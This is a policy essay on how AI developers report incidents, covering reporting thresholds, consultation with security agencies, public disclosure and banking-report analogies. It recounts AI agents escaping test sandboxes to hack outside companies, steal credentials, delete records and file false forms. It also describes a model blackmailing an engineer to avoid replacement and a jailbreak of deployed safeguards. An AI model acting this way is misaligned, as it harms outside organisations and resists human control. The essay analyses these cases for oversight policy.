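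A legislature could address this difficulty without leaving the 36 events unreported. It could set a minimum standard of monitoring, so that the careless company would be in breach for failing to look. Regulators could also judge a company by how quickly it finds events and whether it fixes the cause, rather than by how many it reports. Without measures like these, though, the trade groups are right that a low threshold rewards companies for not looking.

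### What the California report advised

Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) after vetoing SB 1047. It is the best support for starting with a high threshold, because Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it, had no evident commercial reason to want fewer reports. The report recommends "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine for systems that collect accounts of harm or other unexpected effects once a product is in use. It advises governments to begin with narrow criteria and "a tightly defined set of harms" so that reports are consistent and complete. In other fields, overly broad criteria have sometimes risked "drowning signal in noise".

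Bommasani and colleagues also advise agencies to review the reports frequently, look for unexpected risks and revise the criteria. They suggest that legislators consider giving agencies enough authority to widen the criteria, and note that California has widened its data breach law several times as new threats appeared. SB 53 starts with narrow criteria but does not give agencies this authority, so the criteria will remain narrow unless the legislature widens them.

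The report is also more favourable to mandatory reporting than the trade groups are. It expects the cost to be limited, since companies would report only when something happens, and it suggests asking for more documentation for more serious events. It proposes requiring developers to report and inviting users to do so, rather than requiring developers to report only grave events and leaving the rest to their discretion.

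Finally, Bommasani and colleagues were writing mainly about harm after a model's release. They even suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from some mandatory reporting by testing a model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. Many of the 2026 incidents happened during such tests. Their advice to start narrow was reasonable given the evidence in June 2025, but by their own method, a year of break-ins from test environments is a reason to revisit the criteria.

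### The 2026 cases under a harm threshold

The main objection to this position is that it would have excluded most of what the public now knows. There is no public evidence that any of the seven main cases of 2026 killed or injured anyone, so a threshold of death or injury would have covered none of them. A broader test that included damage to outsiders' computer systems might have covered the five intrusions, depending on what the agents did once inside. It would probably still have excluded the visa applications and the false police tip.

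The exact definition of harm therefore matters. In one of the July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered loss of control that damaged property, and the committee's amendments defined property to include intangible property. Under that wording, Anthropic would arguably have had to report the incident to California. Under the law as passed, deleting the records does not count as reportable harm unless somebody was hurt or the losses were enormous.

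Supporters of a high threshold reply that voluntary channels can cover events that fall below it. The federal practices already provide one such channel, the SAFE draft would add another, and developers published most of the roughly 30 known cases without a clear legal duty to do so. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. A company might describe an embarrassing near miss more freely if the law does not require it to.

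The reply is strongest for events that every developer wants to understand, such as a fault in widely used sandbox software. It is weaker when a company would prefer that nobody knew, as OpenAI's silence about the German wiki suggests. Bommasani and colleagues warn that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines, and that reporting works better when those required to report share an interest in the problem.

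If developers voluntarily send their near misses to CAISSI, its staff will have as many reports to read as under a mandatory rule, unless they may leave some unread. California allows Cal OES to do this with reports from the public. Extending this permission to developers' voluntary reports would reduce the workload, but someone would still have to skim them to find any that matter.

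## The case for consulting security agencies before wider disclosure

Supporters of prior consultation want developers to ask a security agency what would be dangerous to publish before they tell the public or competitors about an incident. They argue that even if most incidents are safe to publish, a developer often can't tell which ones aren't, because the government holds the information needed to judge.

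### What a developer may not know

Suppose an agent under test gets into a county's tax website through a flaw in the software behind its online forms. The developer thinks this is minor because the agent read nothing private and the county can fix the flaw in an afternoon. CISA might know that 40 other public bodies run the same software and that a foreign group has been trying to break into two of them. If the developer's report describes the flaw, the group learns how to get in before most of those bodies know about it.

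Publication can also help attackers even if it doesn't expose any particular system. If a developer announces that its unreleased model can hack into power stations without human help, hostile governments learn that such a model is possible and that the developer has one worth stealing.

An agency may also be able to connect events that the companies involved see as unrelated. If one agency had heard about both the unauthorised messages at OpenAI in May and the attack on Hugging Face in July, it might have suspected a link before OpenAI did.

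An agency can start looking for linked events as soon as it has the developer's report, so nobody else needs to wait for that search. The risk of teaching attackers is a better reason for delay, because a developer cannot take back a public report. But that risk mainly justifies delaying the publication of technical details, and is a much weaker reason to delay a private call to the organisation that the agent entered.

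### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

The most detailed plan of this kind is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). Joe O'Brien and colleagues wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, after interviewing 66 experts. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it.

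The plan covers dual-use capabilities rather than incidents. It takes its definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A dual-use capability is high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Examples include making it much easier for non-experts to acquire weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Evading control through deception overlaps with concerning model behaviour, and O'Brien and colleagues add that a model's tendency to cause extreme harm may also be worth reporting.

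The process has five steps:

1. A finder discovers the capability. This could be the developer, an evaluator working under contract, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, which would ideally be a single office that Congress creates inside the US government. Developers would have to report. An outside researcher would also tell the developer.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes noteworthy ones to a working group for that kind of risk.
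4. The agency that leads the group verifies the finding and brings in other "defenders", meaning anyone who can reduce the danger. Depending on the risk, these might be other agencies, rival AI companies, cloud providers or firms that make DNA to order.
5. The defenders prepare while as few people as possible know about the capability. The public hears afterwards.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a lead agency for each kind of risk.

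| Capability | Proposed lead |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Cyberattacks | CISA |
| Deception, persuasion and political manipulation | CISA |
| Acting autonomously and escaping control | A new team in the coordinator's own office |

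Most of the 2026 incidents involved agents acting autonomously, the one category for which O'Brien and colleagues could not name an existing agency. In 2024, a developer seeking expert advice about an escaped agent would have had no obvious organisation to contact.

In one of their hypothetical cases, which illustrates the benefit they hope for, a developer finds partway through training that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the finding and takes it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Over the following months, agencies and the developer use the model to find and repair flaws in American infrastructure. A year later, a hostile state attacks with a similar model it has built, but achieves almost nothing.

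This argument assumes that the capability stays secret for long enough and that operators repair their systems in time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the first assumption, since they think early warning works only if attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. If the model might escape, the developer also needs enough security to keep control of it.

These conditions help show which incidents call for consultation. The false tip to Philadelphia's police came from a publicly available model through a public form, so secrecy would have protected nothing. The case for consultation is much stronger when an unreleased model breaks into systems through unknown flaws.

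Consultation may also protect the developer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model might work out classified information from public sources. Under American law, receiving or mishandling nuclear secrets can be a crime, although it is unclear how this applies to a model's output. A developer may need government experts to recognise such a secret.

They estimate that the coordinator would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At the upper end, each employee would handle about 67 reports a year. The cost would take up most of CAISSI's present budget, so CAISSI would need more money to do this job properly.

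The plan has two weaknesses when applied to incidents. First, O'Brien and colleagues would keep training data and training techniques out of the reports because thieves might want them. That is sensible for a report about what a model can do, but the cause of a control incident may lie in how the developer trained the model, and the report could then omit it. Second, they ask for deadlines for reporting to the coordinator but not for ending the secrecy. Since they aim to give defenders "maximal time", and defenders can almost always use more, the secrecy could continue indefinitely.

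### Different information for different recipients

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose differential disclosure as another way to limit the danger. Under this scheme, a developer gives each recipient only the information it needs. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, and the scheme is designed to protect companies' commercial secrets.

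| Information | Government | Other developers that take part | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment: architecture, data, training methods, current and planned uses | Yes | No | No |
| Risks and harms: safety tests, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigations: safeguards, monitoring, security standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A report to competitors on a safety incident would describe what happened but leave out how the developer built the model. Competitors and experts could receive some reports without the developer's name, while the government would get the name too. A developer could also limit what each government agency receives, for example by giving evidence of a dangerous biological capability only to the agencies that work on biological threats.

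Only developers that contribute information would receive any from the others. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that each company pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. Without rules like these, a company could learn from other companies' mistakes while not reporting its own.

The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. A method for making a model follow instructions is both a training technique and a safeguard, and Kolt and colleagues do not say whether competitors should see it. An anonymous report may also reveal its source, because readers can sometimes recognise a company by the tests it runs.

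This paper offers limited support for telling government first. Kolt and colleagues describe what each recipient should be told, but they raise without answering the question of whether governments and other recipients should be told at different times. A developer could follow their scheme and send all three versions at the same time. This is an attractive compromise in many cases, since the agency gets the sensitive details immediately and the other recipients don't have to wait for their versions.

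They also say that a government recipient should be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, act on it, and judge impartially. Few bodies met all four standards in 2024, and CAISSI would struggle to meet them now. Neither paper gives a separate role to the organisation that an agent has harmed. In 2024 the main worry was what people might do with a powerful model.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

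Nobody has built either system in full, but companies have built part of one among themselves. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, took part in an information-sharing pilot. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share safety information. Experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Competitors have to settle questions of secrecy and competition law before they can talk freely, so they could hardly set up such a channel during an emergency.

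The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards;
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including model autonomy.

Recipients may use the information for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing models or planning for incidents, so a company could not use a rival's warning to market its own products. An escaped agent could fall under the category of model autonomy, although most of the Forum's examples involve attacks on models and misuse by people.

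The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In a May issue brief, the Forum credited the first year with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Both documents are the Forum's own accounts of its success, and neither gives a count that an outsider could check.

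The agreement does not yet amount to consultation with government. In May the Forum was still exploring how to share information with government partners. The brief does describe how a developer might voluntarily tell an agency about a new capability or early results from its own tests, with the two sides agreeing what is useful to share. It warns that companies will share less if such talks can trigger a formal duty to report. Regulators can reasonably answer that if the talks did not trigger that duty, a company could easily get round the law by mentioning an incident informally instead of reporting it.

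### What developers have promised governments

Developers have published only limited promises to notify governments, and most concern what a model can do. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares companies' safety practices, looked for such promises.

| Developer | Promise to notify government, as of November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will notify a relevant US government body if a model needs stronger protections than the company's second safety level |
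| Google DeepMind | Aims to share relevant information with appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
| OpenAI, Meta and xAI | None found |

The institute also found no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of these five companies. Anthropic's promise was firmer than Google's, because Google only "aims" to share information and decides for itself whether the risk is material. Neither promise would have required the company to contact the government about an agent that submitted false forms, because both depended on the model's general capability or the protection it needed.

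Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, effective 24 February 2026 (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, April 2026), so the promise in the table may have been changed or dropped.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had the most practical arrangement in the institute's comparison. It told the institute that it had points of contact in relevant government agencies and a protocol for reaching them within 24 hours, organised by type of risk. This was the company's own description, and it does not show how the protocol works in practice.

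American developers signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* lists its commitments as internal controls, dedicated internal teams, outside auditors and an independent oversight committee. In December the White House reported that the companies would have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Auditors may notice an incident that a company has failed to report, but none of the listed commitments is to consult the government about one.

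### Anthropic's October briefings

The October 2026 disclosures are the best-documented recent example of a developer talking to government before publishing, though they involved little consultation. According to Business Standard, Anthropic wrote that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. But the Super Intelligence Force heard only on the day of publication, leaving it at most a few hours to suggest changes, and there is no public sign that it asked for any. The contact seems to have been more a courtesy than a request for advice.

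Anthropic's report named none of the outside organisations, which the company said some of them had requested. The affected parties therefore had more visible influence over the report than any security agency. Philadelphia's police had already identified themselves that morning, and a State Department official confirmed the visa applications to reporters, so the omission did not keep the names secret for long. But it let each organisation decide whether to identify itself, and the public still learned what the models had done.

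The White House's reaction counts against the view that the government wants to hear first and have everyone else wait. In its statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, the Force demanded immediate openness with the affected organisations and the public. It did not ask for a period of secrecy or for advance approval of reports. Taken literally, the demand means that a developer could not delay calling a victim while it consulted an agency.

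The government may still ask for earlier warning. Hoefer recounts that, at its first formal meeting, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for developers to flag incidents. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the planned system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Developers could give the government early warning and still tell others on the same day.

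Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that Britain's AI Security Institute planned to evaluate advanced models and help people exchange information about them. Neither aim requires a developer to consult the institute before telling anyone else, and the institute did not ask for this priority in its early statements.

### A named contact

Consultation works only if a developer knows whom to call before anything goes wrong. An American company with an escaped agent could now reasonably call CAISSI, the NSA, CISA or the Super Intelligence Force, and each might assume that another was handling it. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a single coordinator partly to avoid this. The federal practices narrow the choice to CAISSI and the NSA. The NSA already has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped write the practices, according to the National Law Review, so it would be a logical place for a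 contact with access to classified information.

The contact should also be someone whose job is defence. A developer that consults the Super Intelligence Force is talking to enforcers as well as security officials. One of the Force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. The Justice Department has its own task force, which organises criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main contact with the Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A company's lawyers will notice that an early, uncertain account given to either body could reach the other.

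Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* reports that members of the Force, at a White House meeting in November, urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that developers would report serious ones. Its source is an unnamed official quoted by Bloomberg. This was only a recommendation, so a developer could not safely rely on it when deciding what to tell an agency by telephone.

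### A short, fixed period

Agencies should have a deadline to respond, and a developer that hears nothing by then should be free to publish. One workable rule would give the agency three working days to object. An agency that objected would have to specify which details to withhold and when the developer could publish them, such as the day after a fix becomes available. The developer could publish the rest immediately.

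A consultation period of three working days could have affected the July disclosures differently. Anthropic had found its three incidents by Friday 24 July and published its report on Thursday 30 July. If it had called an agency that Friday, the period would have ended on Wednesday, so consultation need not have delayed the report. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face on Monday 20 July and announced this the next day. The same rule could have delayed its announcement until Thursday 23 July or later. Hugging Face had already published news of the attack, so a delay would have protected less. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's announcement, so delaying that announcement could also have delayed the discovery of three other break-ins.

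The consultation period should therefore be a maximum, and an agency with no objection should say so within hours. The period also cannot suspend a legal deadline, so a developer required to report to the EU's AI Office within five days would still have to do so, whatever an American agency advised.

### No veto over notice to victims

The agency should have no power to block or delay a developer from warning an organisation whose systems the developer's AI agent has compromised. O'Brien and colleagues' reasoning supports this, although they did not discuss victims separately. Their plan gives early information to those who can reduce the danger, and the owner of a compromised system can do so by changing its passwords and fixing the vulnerability. They also describe the coordinator as a minimum channel that leaves developers free to tell others directly.

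A private call to the victim reveals far less to attackers than a public report. The agency could ask the victim to keep the details confidential while other users of the same software repair their systems. The hardest case would be if the agency suspected that someone inside the affected organisation was working for an attacker. Even then, the agency could tell the developer which person to call, and the organisation would still find out that day.

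The limit matters even more when the victim is in another country. O'Brien and colleagues designed their process for the United States and left cross-border sharing for later research. When OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare portal, an American agency could have judged the risk to American systems, but it had no responsibility for Australian patients' records. If OpenAI had waited for American advice before contacting the Australian government, a foreign government would have decided how soon Services Australia could start protecting the records.

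## The case for telling affected parties and the public without waiting

Supporters of immediate disclosure want a developer that learns of an incident to contact everyone affected at once and publish a short account within days. The developer would also tell a security agency, but would not wait for a reply. Supporters argue that victims and outside researchers can do things an agency cannot do for them, and that a developer and an agency talking privately may agree to tell nobody else.

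### What victims can do once they know

In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Stolen credentials work until their owner cancels them. Anthropic could stop the test and secure its own copy, but only the company could cancel the credentials, check whether anyone else had used them and warn the people listed in the database.

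The victim of an incident often can't discover it alone. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that whoever caused the incident may hold the main record of it, and may not read that record until something else prompts a search. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion itself, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), so the firm is wrong to say that the affected companies in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases failed to identify the activity themselves.

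Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. It contacted the FBI and had to reconstruct the attack without the agents' records, which OpenAI held. According to ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, the safeguards on leading AI models blocked the investigators' requests to analyse the attack because the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team had to switch to other models.

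A public notice can also reach affected people whom nobody has yet identified. After Hugging Face published its account, ThaiCERT advised the platform's users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. Users could take these steps before anyone had established that the agents were OpenAI's. As it continued its review, OpenAI later found four compromised accounts at four other online services, so its first announcement could not have covered every victim.

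### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check a developer's account only if they can read it. Casar learned from OpenAI's published report that one of the company's teams had seen unauthorised messages in May. If OpenAI had given that report only to an agency, he would have had to guess that there was an earlier warning to ask about.

In July, Anthropic blamed the set-up of its tests, but it also published evidence against that explanation, quoting a model's reasoning that publishing harmful code on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Readers could therefore question the explanation weeks before Anthropic revised it. Lowenstein Sandler, for example, warned others not to let it narrow the lessons they drew.

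Private reviewers can sometimes see more than any public report would contain. OpenAI (2026) wrote in an update to its July announcement that it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour. These reviews are valuable, but OpenAI arranged them itself, and the public can judge the findings only if someone publishes them.

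Supporters of immediate disclosure also worry that a private channel to government makes it easier to keep incidents quiet. A developer would want to avoid embarrassment, and an agency might want to hide a capability from foreign rivals or avoid explaining why it missed a warning. The two could agree not to publish, and the victim could not object because it would not know about the incident. There is no public evidence that this happened in 2026, although a successful agreement would leave none. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki without any known encouragement from an agency, and official approval would have made its silence easier to defend.

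### How one disclosure led to another

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic used its report on that search to urge other laboratories to do the same. Five days after the report, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed an incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model. The timing alone doesn't show that the report prompted the institute's disclosure.

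Those who favour telling an agency first could reply that the agency can warn other developers confidentially. The July cases show how such a warning might fall short. OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's had used an internet connection left open by mistake. An alert about the flaw would have given Anthropic a reason to update its software. The more general public news, that agents had left a supposedly closed test and broken into another company, led Anthropic to ask whether its own agents had done the same.

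A well-written confidential alert could have raised that question too. But after a public announcement, customers, journalists and legislators can ask every other developer whether it has checked, which gives a reluctant company a reason to look.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

A government that hears early may also act before it understands the problem. The closest example is the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, although it did not begin with a report from Anthropic.

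Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

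The government says Anthropic left it little choice. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found the bypass and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, and the administration issued the order "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks considered any way round the safeguards serious because they were meant to keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, citing Politico, reports that officials reviewed Amazon's findings with the NSA, which saw enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. A senior official said they had spent hours "begging" the company to work with them.

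Anthropic's side disputes almost all of this. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected. Another said that officials called at 1 pm on Friday and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, without explaining the threat. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order contained no specific details of the concern. The company understood the bypass to consist essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

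The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had tested whether other models could reproduce Amazon's findings, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do this too, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

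The public evidence suggests that the bypass was less dangerous than officials believed, but much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the NSA has not published its analysis. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 100 security leaders made a similar case in an open letter. The government can point out that Anthropic produced a fix within three weeks. The fix blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests than before. The public record does not show whether Amodei refused to co-operate or never had a proper chance to.

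The episode shows that a warning can make a company lose its newest product within about a day, before outside experts have had time to check the claim. It does not show what happens to a developer that reports its own incident, because the warning came from Amazon. The warning also concerned a way for users to get round safeguards, not a model acting without instructions.

That could make developers reluctant to consult. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warns that the order could discourage laboratories from being transparent with the government. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* similarly argues that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI, the federal testing centre at NIST, if what they share can lead to enforcement. The article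 also criticises the settlement, which officials and Anthropic negotiated privately without publishing criteria to guide the next company.

A developer could draw the opposite lesson and decide that it might be safer to contact officials first and give them its own account. Saying nothing would not have protected Anthropic from Amazon's call. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant bypasses and to share its threat reports with it before publishing them. The order may have made Anthropic consult more often, but nobody can yet tell whether the company will be as candid as before.

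Publication also would not have protected Anthropic from a hasty order, because public alarm can push officials to act faster. The episode is better evidence for letting independent experts check a finding before officials act on it, since Moussouris could judge Amazon's report without anyone publishing the prompts.

### Secret reports and public summaries

New York and California both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Supporters of openness object that residents won't be able to compare what a developer told the state with what it told everyone else, or tell whether officials acted on a warning. The exemptions have a reasonable purpose, because a full report may contain trade secrets, personal data or directions for breaking into a system that its owner has not yet fixed.

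Officials could publish summaries and keep the full reports confidential. Tsipursky, in *AI near misses*, proposes this for Australia, in an opinion piece about AI systems used by government and business. Each public entry would describe:

- the system's purpose and the kind of organisation using it;
- the process affected and the nature of the failure;
- how someone detected the problem and what prevented greater harm;
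- what the organisation changed, whether it still uses the system, and whether the failure happened again.

Most of these details about the false tip to Philadelphia's police would be harmless to publish. In an entry, the developer could report that its model invented a witness report during a test task, that a spam filter caught it, and that the developer found it 72 days later. Another developer could learn from this to check whether its own test agents can submit forms.

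Readers would learn more from summaries of individual incidents than from the anonymised annual totals that California plans to publish, because a figure such as "six incidents" leaves out what failed. If developers wrote the summaries, the state could compare them with the confidential reports and correct any that were misleading.

### Headlines about the most open developer

Publishing concerning findings can harm a company's reputation. In May 2025 Anthropic released a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Opus 4. In one test, set in an invented company, the model read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers had designed the test to leave the model little choice but to accept replacement or resort to blackmail, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. Headlines then described a model that blackmailed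 engineers to avoid being switched off. Someone who read only the headlines might not have realised that the engineer and the affair were fictional.

A month after the coverage, Lynch and colleagues published tests of 16 models from several developers and found that blackmail was common among them. One of the models was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released that April without a system card. The coverage had made the behaviour look peculiar to Claude, but Anthropic had attracted the headlines because it had run the test and published the result.

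If this happens often, a company may decide that it is safer not to look for concerning behaviour, or not to publish what it finds. Anthropic continued to publish unflattering results despite the headlines about it. The headlines may still have discouraged its competitors from publishing, but outsiders can't tell because they can't count unpublished findings.

Publishing less would leave the public more dependent on leaks. It would be better to make the reports easier to compare and to show how often the behaviour occurred. In Anthropic's July search, for example, about one test run in 23,500 led to a break-in. This figure doesn't make the break-ins less serious for the victims, but it would help readers compare Anthropic with a competitor that had searched its records equally carefully.

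### Announcing an incident without explaining the method

The main argument against quick publication is that it can teach others a dangerous method. But a developer can announce that something happened without explaining how to do it. Suppose an agent under test gets into a hospital's booking system through an unknown flaw in a common login program. The developer could divide the information like this:

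| Information | Hospital | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The date, and the fact that an AI agent acted without instructions | Immediately | Within days |
| What the agent read or changed | Immediately, in full | Within days, in outline |
| The hospital's name | Already known | Only if the hospital agrees |
| The name of the login program | Immediately | After a repair is available |
| The commands that exploited the flaw | In confidence, if needed for the repair | Perhaps never |

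The hospital can protect its patients on the first day, and the public soon learns that an agent has escaped. An attacker who reads the announcement does not learn which program to attack or how.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in July. It described the incidents and the general techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, but did not name the organisations. It promised to release one lightly edited transcript and temporarily withheld the rest to protect the victims. The techniques were already well known, so describing them in general terms taught attackers very little.

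A developer can also use this distinction to withhold too much. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing. Disclosing the date would have helped other companies decide which of their logs to search, without giving attackers any useful information. A developer that withholds a detail should therefore be able to explain how an attacker could use it.

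A public announcement is sometimes dangerous, such as one revealing that an unreleased model can hack into power stations. The developer would then have a good reason to delay it, but could still privately warn any power company whose systems the model had entered.

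## Do low thresholds bury useful reports?

Authorities in banking, drug safety and data protection have tried to cut the number of reports they receive. Their experience supports the warning that a low threshold attracts weak reports. It is less clear that useful reports go unread as a result, because that depends on how the recipient handles the reports.

### How a bank comes to file a report

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect crime or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The report goes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which keeps it in a database that investigators can search.

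A restaurant owner who deposits $9,500 in cash on four days in a row may be splitting up a larger sum to avoid the report that banks must file on any cash transaction above $10,000, or the restaurant may have had a good week. If the bank doesn't report the deposits as suspicious and the owner turns out to be laundering money, the bank may face a fine. If it reports an honest customer, the report takes an employee between half an hour and three hours, by a FinCEN estimate from the early 2000s, and the customer can't sue over it.

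A bank in doubt therefore has good reason to file. Financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 13,000 a day. They also filed 21.5 million of the automatic cash reports, which require no judgement.

Of the three regimes, the SAR is closest to the behaviour-based threshold that supporters of early AI reporting want. A bank reports conduct that looks wrong before it knows what the conduct means, even if nobody has lost money.

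### What investigators do with 4.8 million reports

Investigators do use the database. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act. These include the cash reports as well as SARs. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of the data in fiscal 2025.

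FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its search tool. Ninety-one per cent of those who searched the data found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime, and 90 per cent said it helped them identify new leads. These figures probably overstate the system's value somewhat, because FinCEN was surveying users about its own product and people who find the database useless are unlikely to use it regularly. FinCEN also warns that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results.

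In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, published figures from 19 banks' own records for 2017. At the median bank, about 4% of suspicious activity reports (SARs) led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The institute wanted lighter rules, and the 4% doesn't include reports that investigators read without contacting the bank.

Both sides can be right, because many FBI investigations involve a report but most reports play no part in one. In fiscal 2025, 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to a SAR or a cash report. About 20,000 SARs, or 0.4% of the year's total, named people under investigation in the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists. Other agencies also use the data, and a report may become useful years later, so 0.4% is well below the share that will ever be needed.

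Investigators mostly search the database for people they already suspect, to see what banks have reported about them. They much less often discover an unknown suspect through a report. At the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service, 88.6% of cases opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one bank filing on the main subject, but only 11.7% of investigations began with a bank filing. About nine-tenths of those investigations began with a SAR.

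The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, presents the 11.7% as evidence that bank reports are losing value for the fourth year in a row. Cato is slightly wrong to attribute the whole figure to SARs, and one investigation in nine is not a trivial yield. But the figure is the right one for judging whether reports give early warning.

Some reports are useful only when analysed together. FinCEN analysed 67,540 reports linked to suspected human smuggling between 2023 and 2025 and found that money services businesses, such as firms that wire cash abroad, had filed about 97% of them, a pattern no single report could have revealed. Near-miss reports from AI developers might also reveal a pattern if a dozen unremarkable ones all mentioned the same sandbox software.

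Critics' central claim is that the volume of SARs hides the valuable ones. This is plausible, but after three decades of SARs, nobody knows how many good reports investigators have missed. The ABA Banking Journal, a bankers' trade magazine, reported in 2022 that GAO had found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports or whether the reports affect their cases. FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks which filings were worth making. GAO has since called for a consistent way to track the results of federal efforts against illicit finance.

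### FinCEN's attempts to cut low-value filing

In FAQs issued in October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that a transaction close to the $10,000 limit does not require a SAR unless the bank has some reason to suspect a crime, as Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains. A bank therefore does not have to report the restaurant owner's deposits merely because each one is $9,500.

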